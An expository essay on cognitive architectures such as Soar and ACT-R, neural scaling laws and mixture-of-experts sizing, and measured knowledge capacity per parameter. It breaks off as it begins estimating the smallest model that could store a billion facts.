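ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, also uses if–then rules, but its main purpose is to model human thinking. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes its working memory as a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small record. Only one rule fires at a time. To add 3 and 4, one rule might request the sum from long-term memory, which copies the fact 3 + 4 = 7 into a buffer, and another rule would then read the answer. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that ACT-R's retrieval speed depends on a fact's activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. ACT-R can therefore predict how long a person will take as well as what they will answer.

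ACT-R's small buffers are a handicap in practical work. According to Laird, people who build ACT-R agents for real-world tasks often add task-specific buffers. An agent that processes language, for instance, may have extra buffers for intermediate results. In these cases the architecture grows along with the knowledge, which a fixed architecture was supposed to avoid.

Soar's machinery grew too, though in a more general way. Up to version 8, its designers tried to get new abilities by combining the few mechanisms it already had. Version 9 added the separate memories for facts and experiences. Rosenbloom has continued the older approach in Sigma, which he began in 2008. *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes his aim of "functional elegance", or getting many abilities from a few general mechanisms. *The Sigma Cognitive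 Architecture and System* (2017) lists three other aims: to cover perception and movement as well as thought, to serve both as a model of people and as a practical tool, and to run fast enough.

Sigma's main mechanism is a factor graph, a network that connects uncertain quantities with the constraints between them. Suppose a speech sound could be "b" or "p". The part of the graph that represents the sound sends its probabilities to the part that represents the word. If the sentence is about cricket, "bat" is more likely than "pat", and the word part sends back a message that makes "b" more likely. The same procedure can handle logical rules, because a rule is a constraint with no uncertainty.

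The best evidence for Rosenbloom's approach is an experiment in recognizing phones, the individual sounds of speech. USC ICT, the University of Southern California institute where he developed Sigma, reports that the researchers added all the necessary knowledge on top of the architecture, without any new mechanism. But they also extended the front end that prepares the sound, so they added more than knowledge inside the graph. Recognizing phones also falls far short of understanding speech.

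OpenCog, an open-source project that Ben Goertzel and others started in 2008, combines several different programs, including one for uncertain logical reasoning, one that evolves small programs and one that selects which information deserves attention. They all read and write the same store of knowledge, a large network of concepts and relations. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, another can help. When Soar gets stuck, it instead runs its one decision cycle again to look for a way forward. A design like OpenCog's probably requires more code at the start, because people have to write each method and make it work with the others.

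### What the architectures have in common

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, proposed a summary of what the field agreed on. They first called it a standard model of the mind, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for skills and a long-term memory for facts. Learning can change what is in the memories but not how the parts connect. In each cycle, the skill memory selects and carries out one internal action, which takes about 50 milliseconds when the model represents a person. Long sequences of these steps are supposed to produce planning, language and reasoning about one's own thoughts, so the model has no separate modules for them.

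If the Common Model is right, the architecture of a general system can be described briefly. But the agreement behind the model is limited. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model has a glaring omission and question whether the standard of evidence for convergence is good enough. The second objection seems fair. Soar, ACT-R and Sigma were the main designs behind the model, and Rosenbloom helped create two of them, so their similarity is much weaker evidence than if three unconnected groups had arrived at the same design. The similarity also doesn't show that any of the designs is enough for general competence.

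### Eight thousand rules for flying aircraft

The largest test of how much knowledge an architecture needs was TacAir-Soar, which researchers developed between 1992 and 1997. It flew simulated aircraft in military training exercises. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* reports that it could carry out most of the airborne missions that the U.S. military flew in fixed-wing aircraft. It pursued several levels of goals in real time, kept track of the situation, coordinated with people and other simulated pilots, accepted new orders in flight, and communicated in standard military language. The paper attributes the advance mainly to scale and integration rather than to a new mechanism.

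TacAir-Soar can fly most of an air force's missions, and Laird reports that it has more than 8,000 rules. He calls it, together with a sister system for helicopters, the largest Soar system anyone has built. Soar rules usually take several lines, so I assume 500 characters for each. The rules would then take up about 4 megabytes, less than 1/700 of the 3 gigabytes estimated for Cyc.

One could try to reach general competence by repeating this for every kind of work. If 1,000 occupations each needed 8,000 rules, the total would be 8 million rules, or 4 gigabytes. Cyc's staff entered about 15,000 assertions per person-year, and at that rate the work would take a little over 500 person-years. The real figure would surely be higher, since a rule for flying in formation is harder to write and test than a statement that surgeons are doctors. But even several thousand person-years of labor would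 be possible. The more serious problem is that 1,000 such specialists would be no better prepared for unfamiliar tasks than a collection of expert systems.

### How much carries over to a new domain

The important question is then how much of the knowledge written for one task helps with the next. Laird's list of Soar agents gives a mixed answer:

| Soar system | What it did | Where its knowledge came from |
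|---|---|---|
| TacAir-Soar (1992–1997) | flew simulated combat missions | over 8,000 rules |
| NTD-Soar (1994) | modeled a NASA test director before shuttle launches | existing language and vision models, plus knowledge of shuttle testing |
| MOUTBOT (2004) | defended a simulated building against military trainees | knowledge of urban combat |
| Rosie (from 2011) | played games and ran errands as a robot | built-in knowledge of language and learning, then spoken or typed lessons |
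| Remote Associates model (from 2018) | solved word-association puzzles | large existing collections of word associations |

Some parts were reusable. NL-Soar, which processes restricted English, was used in both NTD-Soar and an early agent that learned from instruction. But researchers still had to supply new knowledge for each kind of work, and one agent's language ability did not automatically become available to the others. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) describe this as a general limitation. A person usually has to translate a problem into a form that a cognitive system can use before the system can start on it.

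Rosie is the best attempt to reduce this work. A teacher explains a new game in simple English, and Rosie learns its goal, its legal moves, the ways to lose and any special vocabulary, such as "captured". It can often generalize from a single lesson. By 2022 it had learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. Teaching a lesson takes much less work than writing rules by hand, but it depends on the knowledge that researchers had already built into Rosie. Laird writes that Soar agents without this knowledge don't simply learn new tasks from scratch, and that Rosie itself doesn't get far without a person closely guiding it.

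Soar had room for a large body of common-sense knowledge, but nobody had supplied it. Its memories have held millions of rules, facts and experiences, and in some cases tens of millions, while the agent still reacted in real time. Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities he considered important for a humanlike agent. He gave it a "yes" for 8, including real-time action and the use of many kinds of knowledge; a "partial" for 5, including language and learning; and a "no" for 2, a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He added that a harsher judge might reduce many of the yeses to "partial", because showing an ability on a few tasks doesn't prove that it works on all of them.

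### A language model in place of the programmer

Language models contain much of the common sense that Soar lacked, and Laird's group soon tried them. In *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021) considered how an agent might get task knowledge from a language model. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) combined a language model with human instruction, search and direct experience in a simulated office robot.

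A plausible answer from the model may not suit the robot's situation. For example, the model might recommend putting a mug in the dishwasher when the room has no dishwasher. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2023) therefore had the agent collect many answers from the model and evaluate them before using one. The agent reached 77 to 94% task completion after learning each task once without human supervision, and 100% with supervision. The person's job also became easier, because they mostly approved or rejected answers that the agent had already checked, instead of explaining the task.

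Other groups have used language models at different points in the process. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), the model writes Soar rules from a description in ordinary language. The paper's example is the water-jug puzzle, in which one has to measure an exact amount of water using jugs of other sizes. Soar's best solution takes five decision cycles. *Cognitive Architectures*, an online survey, puts the method's success rate at over 86% on benchmark tasks. This would save programmers from writing many rules by hand, but the puzzle is a much smaller problem than those TacAir-Soar handles with its 8,000 rules.

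*CogRec* (2025) describes a product-recommendation agent that consults a language model only when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the advice into a permanent rule, so the agent need not ask again. This is attractive because the system gains knowledge where it had a gap, but chunking does not check whether the advice was true. It ensures only that the new rule follows from the reasoning in the substate, so one bad answer could affect every similar decision afterward.

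An architecture can also help the language model. Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, built an agent for kitchen tasks that started with a language model's general knowledge, then checked and corrected it through experience. It was more efficient than an agent that relied entirely on the language model. This makes sense for repeated tasks, because running a stored rule takes far less computation than querying a large model again.

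These success rates come from small domains such as tidying, cooking and puzzles, and full integration is at an early stage. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a design in which a language model translates for a Soar agent and supplies common sense. It reports that the project had so far done little to connect the two.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong mechanisms

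One reading of this history is that the architectures had the right design and lacked only knowledge. Soar could already act in real time, plan, remember what had happened and explain which rules it had used. Once a language model supplied some common sense, agents could learn tasks with much less human help. The harnesses that developers now build around language models have some of the same parts as these architectures. The model's input text serves as working memory, files serve as long-term memory, and a loop chooses and carries out one action after another. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses designs such as Soar as a template for organizing these agents.

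On the other reading, the fixed, hand-designed mechanisms were themselves the limit. Soar's designers expected language to come from knowledge added to the architecture, but after four decades even Rosie could not process unrestricted language. Soar also lacked ways to learn new perceptual categories, to learn general facts automatically and to predict what its environment would do. A system with those gaps has to get most of its knowledge from people, so Soar's lack of knowledge may have resulted from its design. Laird leaves open whether Soar's lack of common sense comes from missing knowledge, from the architecture or from both. He felt that Soar most lacked the ability to "bootstrap", that is, to grow from the architecture and some innate knowledge into an agent capable across many tasks.

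The second reading seems more convincing about learning. Training gives a language model its common sense by adjusting billions of parameters to fit text, and Soar has no comparable mechanism. Laird, Wray and colleagues have themselves explored adding a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that would learn continuously from an agent's experience and serve as one of Soar's memories. That would change the architecture as well as its contents. The first reading may still be right about the rest of the design, since a language model on its own has no lasting memory of what it did yesterday. A fair test would compare a simple loop with a full architecture such as Soar on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, using the same language model, tools and memory in both.

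Adding a language model makes the system much larger. gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable models, takes up 13.7 gigabytes, over 3,000 times the estimate for TacAir-Soar's rules. Most of what it contains would be useless to a pilot, but nobody had to write any of it as rules.

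## How capability grows with the number of parameters

Developers rely mostly on scaling laws to decide how large to make a language model. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as developers add parameters, data or compute.

### The formula and an example

The error in these formulas is the same loss that microgpt minimizes ($-\ln p$, with $p$ the probability of the correct token), averaged over text that the model did not train on. The best-known formula is

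$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

- $L$ is the average loss per token.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It exists because nobody can know for certain whether the next word of a letter is "Tuesday" or "Thursday".
- $A$ and $B$ set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast those terms shrink.

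If $\alpha$ is 0.34, ten times as many parameters divide the parameter term by $10^{0.34}$, or about 2.2. The floor stays where it was, and so does the data term. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimate $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. With those constants and unlimited text, the loss falls like this:

| Parameters | Parameter term | Loss |
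|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 1.98 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.89 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.85 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 0.20 and the last by only 0.04. Over the whole range, the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 11% to 16%. The loss curve has no kink that would mark the size at which a model becomes competent.

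Training text is always limited, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes two ways that the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of text $D$ can be out of balance. If $N$ is too small for $D$, more text mostly repeats patterns that the model has no room to represent. If $D$ is too small for $N$, there isn't enough text to train all the parameters properly.

To find the five constants, researchers train several hundred fairly small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each. A program then searches for the constants that best reproduce these losses. It compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. Because the search can end on constants that fit poorly, the program repeats it from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes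 that the choice of starting points is entirely heuristic.

### Larger models or more text

The first widely used scaling laws for language models came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss depended strongly on the number of parameters and only weakly on how those parameters were arranged. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When text was plentiful, they could describe the effect of size with

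$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

so that doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. This formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size means halving the text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommends using most of any additional compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be about five times larger and trained on only twice as much text.

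Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found instead that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. With a hundred times the compute, Kaplan's rule multiplies the parameters by about 29 and the text by 3.5, while Hoffmann's multiplies each by 10.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters. The token counts in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and the constants above are enough to see why:

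| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Parameter term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher's extra parameters reduce its loss by 0.031, but its shortage of text adds 0.057. If a developer moves a little compute from text to parameters, raising $N$ by 1% and lowering $D$ by 1%, the parameter term falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the data term rises by about $\beta$ percent. At the best split these changes cancel. Since the two exponents are similar, the two terms must then be about equal, as they nearly are for Chinchilla.

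The two teams disagreed partly because they counted parameters differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work on the discrepancy and notes that Kaplan's team left out the table of token embeddings. This hardly matters for a large model. But one of their small networks, with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, had 393,216 parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in its token table. A trend fitted partly to such networks can easily mislead when extended to large ones.

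### Epoch's correction

Hoffmann's team had estimated the best split in three ways. The third, which used the formula for $L(N,D)$, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization, recovered the losses of 245 training runs from the colors of the dots in one of the original charts. They excluded five outliers and fitted the formula again, and it also gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

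They found two mistakes in the original fit. The search program stopped before it reached the best constants because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. The published value of $\beta$ was also rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set of 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also explained some error ranges so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

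The advice to balance parameters and text has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness* varied the inputs to the original analysis and still reached the same advice. The individual constants are much less certain. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, the recommended ratio moved only from about 20 to 25.6, but $B$ rose from 2,085 to 12,530 and the floor from 1.82 to 1.89. The change in the floor is as large as the whole parameter term of a 100-billion-parameter model, so one can't use the formula to tell how close a very large model is to the best possible loss.

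*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also questions the shape of the formula. It describes this shape as easy to interpret and useful for splitting a budget, but reports that the formula often fits the data significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

### From loss to abilities

A tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in what a model can do. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026, which corresponds to a typical probability for the correct token of 13.5% for Gopher and 13.9% for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

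One reason is that average loss covers every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. In a page of accounts, perhaps three or four tokens depend on getting a sum right, so a model could learn to add and barely change its average loss on ordinary text. It could also lower its loss by learning patterns specific to one website, without gaining any useful ability.

Loss carries some information about breadth. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other text. It improved in parallel with the loss on web pages, with a nearly constant gap between the two. But a smooth curve is not by itself evidence of growing intelligence. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes small transformers that learned to predict random walks on a random network of 8,000 points. Their loss also followed power laws, although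 getting better at that task would never enable a model to draft a contract.

The harder dispute is over whether abilities arrive gradually. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tests, models scored near zero or no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, above which scores rose sharply. If abilities arrive this way, nobody can extrapolate from the results of smaller models to predict what a larger one will be able to do.

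Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument. Suppose, for example, that a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only for a correct final answer. At 60% per step, the model solves 0.6% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team plotted smoother measures, most of the jumps disappeared.

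*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested nineteen language models on questions that require several steps of reasoning about Korean culture. The smaller models scored almost nothing, and then scores rose suddenly. For each step, the researchers fitted a trend using only the weaker models. These trends predicted the stronger models' results on every step except the last, which in one part of the test is a simple division. Models of that size don't suddenly gain the ability to divide, so the more likely explanation is that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

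The jump in that test did not follow the number of parameters either, since it came between a model with 32 billion parameters and a better one with 14 billion. The smaller model had trained on three times as many tokens, which gave it roughly 30% more training compute.

The scoring method doesn't explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with two smooth measures, one of them the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Both also began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that, in small transformers, several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point.

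*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile some of this. It compares small models of the same size, trained on the same data, that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned a skill and others did not, and the share that learned it rose gradually with size. Developers can usually afford only one training run at each large size, so a gradual rise in the odds of learning a skill can look like a sudden jump. Training many copies of a very large model would cost too much, so it's unclear how far this explains the jumps in the models people use.

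Schaeffer's argument seems right about many of the published jumps. It is less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because people often need the whole answer to be correct. If errors are independent, a program that is 80% right on each of ten steps gets all ten right only about 11% of the time, so it is not much use even if its accuracy per step has improved smoothly.

### A minimum for a given loss

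Du and colleagues tie abilities to a loss and not to a number of parameters, and this allows a rough calculation of minimum size. If some ability appears only below a loss of $\ell$, the smallest model that could have it is

$$N_{\min} = \left(\frac{A}{\ell - E}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

because the parameter term alone would otherwise keep the loss above $\ell$. Take Gopher's predicted loss of 2.00 as the threshold. With Epoch's constants, $N_{\min}$ is about 7 billion, one-fortieth of Gopher's size. A model exactly that small would need unlimited text. One with 10 billion parameters would need about 40 trillion tokens and nearly five times Gopher's compute.

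Forty trillion tokens is now a realistic amount of training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. But Hoffmann's training runs used at most 500 billion, so the estimate extends the curve to 80 times as many tokens as the largest run behind it. The estimate also depends heavily on $E$, the constant that changed when Epoch restored five data points.

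The constants apply only to one kind of network trained in one way on one collection of text. Splitting text into tokens differently changes the loss without changing what the model knows, so a threshold measured on one family of models can't be applied to another without adjustment. Designs also differ in how they use parameters. Kaplan and colleagues tested transformers that apply the same parameters several times, and these did slightly better than ordinary transformers of equal size but needed more computation.

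Scaling laws therefore give good evidence that more parameters help when the rest of the recipe stays the same. They even imply a minimum size for reaching a particular loss with that recipe. To establish a minimum size for general competence, someone would also have to find the loss at which a model becomes generally competent and show that no better recipe could reach that loss with fewer parameters. Nobody has done either. General competence probably doesn't correspond to a single loss, since it includes many abilities that may each appear at a different loss.

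### Which parameters count in a sparse model

The formula has one $N$, but a mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, and it isn't obvious which to use. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical upper bound on the error, in which the term for the model's limited capacity depends on the active parameters. Because this is only an upper bound, the inactive experts could still make the actual error much lower.

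*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* compares how well total parameters and active parameters (those used for each token) predict a model's performance. In its experiments, total parameters alone account for about 93% of the variation in performance between models, and active parameters alone for 64%. A formula with both accounts for almost 99%. The total is therefore the better single predictor, but of two models with the same total, the one that runs more of its experts for each token tends to do better.

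In 2025 Samira Abnar and colleagues added this effect to the scaling law. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) sets out their formula, which adds two terms to the earlier one:

$$L(N,D,S) = L(N,D) + c\,(1-S)^{-\lambda} + d\,N^{-\gamma}(1-S)^{-\delta},$$

where $N$ is now the total and $S$, the sparsity, is the fraction of experts that stay idle. The researchers fit $c$, $d$ and the new exponents along with the constants in $L(N,D)$. For Kimi K3, $1-S$ is 16/896, or about 0.018. The term with $c$ grows as more experts stay idle, and the term with $d$ allows the cost of idleness to depend on the size of the model. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law* proposes a formula with more variables, including the active count, and reports a closer fit on its own experiments.

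The formula's penalty for sparsity applies when the total number of parameters stays the same. Developers build such sparse models because they usually have a fixed amount of compute, and leaving more experts idle lets them fit a larger total into that budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted almost the same formula to new training runs and worked out the best design for five budgets. At every budget, greater sparsity raised the best total, lowered the best active count and reduced the loss the model could reach.

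Adding experts has practical limits. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with more experts, the router has to score more options and the hardware has to move more weights. Eventually each expert receives so few tokens at a time that doing less arithmetic no longer saves time. Sparse models also need more fresh text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, which developers have to use when they run short of text.

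The rule of 20 tokens per parameter becomes ambiguous too, because it could refer to active or total parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* trained a group of models with 82 million active parameters on 1.6 billion tokens each. That is 20 tokens per active parameter, but the sparsest model had 765 million parameters in total, so it received only about 2 tokens per total parameter. The larger of DeepSeek's two models had about 21 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly what the rule recommends, but over 670 per active parameter, which is more than thirty times the recommended amount.

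### The sizes of current models

The largest models with downloadable weights are all mixture-of-experts models. Their makers usually publish both total and active parameter counts, although these can differ slightly from the counts in the released files. Z.ai, for example, states 744 billion total parameters for the design behind its GLM models, while SemiAnalysis counts about 753 billion in the published file of GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* confirms that the newer version has the same base model. NVIDIA (2026) lists DeepSeek's August release of V4-Pro at 1.65 trillion, while DeepSeek gives 1.6 trillion, possibly because the release includes an extra module that speeds up text generation. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a rounded size for the French company's newest model, released in October 2026. *K2-Horizon*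 (2026) describes the second-smallest model in this table, released in November.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |
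| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

Total parameter counts have been growing faster than active counts, as expected from the work on sparsity. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones (Mistral, 2025). Its successor has 56% more total parameters but only 20% more active ones. According to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, another Chinese company, MiniMax, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

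The best comparison in the table is between the two DeepSeek models, because one company trained both with similar methods on almost the same amount of text. DeepSeek reports that Flash matches Pro on several tests of multi-step work with tools but falls behind on the harder ones. The scaling laws predict this for models trained the same way, but Pro also had more training compute, so the gap isn't due only to its larger number of parameters.

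Parameter count is a poor guide to which of two companies' models is more capable. SemiAnalysis cites an August 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters. Companies train their models on different text and use different methods after the first stage of training, and the scaling laws hold only when both stay fixed.

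The strongest models are missing from the table. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models, which people can use but not download, held the top four places in Artificial Analysis's ranking on September 1, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers of the leading closed models do not publish their parameter counts. Outsiders can try to estimate the counts from prices and speeds, but those depend as much on hardware and business decisions as on size. So nobody outside these companies can check whether the most capable models are also the largest.

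## How many facts a parameter can store

One way to estimate a closed model's size from outside is to count the facts it can reproduce. A model can't calculate the year a small town was founded the way it can calculate a sum that wasn't in its training data, so if it reliably gives the right year, training must have stored that year in its weights. Each parameter can hold a limited amount of information, so a model that stores many such facts must have many parameters. The same reasoning gives a minimum size for any system that has to contain a particular body of knowledge.

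Both uses depend on the bits per parameter, which is the amount of information a trained model stores divided by its number of parameters. Researchers measure this with synthetic data, because nobody knows how many separate facts an ordinary web page contains or how many of them a reader could have guessed.

### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, then put these details into ordinary English sentences.

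Because the choices are random, the amount of information in them is known exactly. Picking one of 300 equally likely universities takes $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits, and picking one of 100 majors takes 6.6. All the details of one person come to 47.6 bits. If the data set contains 10 million of the 160 million possible names, learning which ones adds about 4 bits per person.

If a trained model gives the correct university with certainty, it gets credit for all 8.2 bits. If it gives the correct one a probability of 50%, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it gets credit for 7.2. Stock phrases in the sentences count for nothing. The bits per parameter are then

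$$R = \frac{N(\log_2 N_0 - u_{\text{name}}) + N(47.6 - u_{\text{details}})}{P},$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $P$ the number of parameters. The two $u$ terms are the average uncertainty, in bits per person, that the model still has about names and details.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a theorem that connects this score to storage. If there are $2^B$ equally likely sets of facts, a model can learn whichever set it receives only if its weights have at least $2^B$ possible settings. Parameters of 8 bits can therefore never store more than 8 bits each. The argument requires the facts to be random, because a programmer could write one fixed set into the code and the model would then need no parameters.

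The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. The number and width of the layers made little difference. Even models without feed-forward networks stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. After a little more training, the models could also answer questions about the people, which means they had stored more than the wording of the sentences.

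### Repetition, junk text and rounding

Conditions in this experiment were nearly ideal, since the data consisted almost entirely of facts and each one appeared 1,000 times. A common fact may appear many times in a single pass through the data, so 1,000 appearances need not require 1,000 passes. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Junk text did much more damage. In one test, where seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the model stored only a twentieth as much knowledge from facts that appeared 100 times as it did without the junk. Putting the same marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though nobody had labeled the marker as a sign of quality. Developers can therefore store more knowledge in the same number of parameters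 by preparing their data better.

Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter. Using 4 bits instead of 8 halves the file size but loses about two-thirds of the knowledge. Kimi K3 and OpenAI's downloadable models use 4-bit formats, so the loss could matter in practice. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method on models trained in the usual way, and the loss may be smaller if developers prepare a model for 4-bit storage during training.

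A network can leave most of its parameters idle for each token and still keep most of its capacity to store facts. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity per total parameter was only about 1.3 times lower than a dense model's, so the idle experts evidently hold facts too.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and estimate fewer than 16 billion in textbooks after removing overlaps. Their 14 billion bits would be under 0.7 bits per word. At Nielsen's rate of 1 bit per letter of English, storing the exact text would take about 100 billion bits, or 50 billion parameters. Facts are only part of a text, so the lower figure may be right,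 but nobody has measured it.

The claim also assumes that the model sees each fact enough times during training. Showing a model 20.5 billion words 1,000 times would take more than 20 trillion words, a large part of the text in a current training run. Important facts already recur in many books, which would reduce the extra repetition needed, but obscure ones may appear only once.

### Memorizing random tokens

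In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on data with no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits.

One study measured what a model had memorized by calculating how many bits it would take to write out the training data using the model's predictions, then subtracting this from the data's full size. Models memorized small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

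Across many models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

This is nearly twice the figure from the biographies. Part of the difference probably comes from the data. A model trained on biographies has to use some of its parameters for English sentences and for connecting each detail to a name, whereas a model trained on random tokens only has to memorize the tokens. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Their models processed about 2 billion sequences, so a set of 36,000 would have repeated more than 50,000 times. When training stopped on the two largest data sets, which repeated only about 500 and 250 times, one model had reached roughly 82% and 55% of its capacity.

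The result also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. For facts that a person would look up by name, 2 bits per parameter seems the better estimate, because the biographies test that kind of recall directly.

All these capacities are tiny compared with the amount of text that models train on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token. When they trained their own models on web text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full, and only then began to improve on new text. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

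### The smallest model for a billion facts

The minimum size follows from a simple division:

$$P_{\min} = \frac{F\,b}{c},$$

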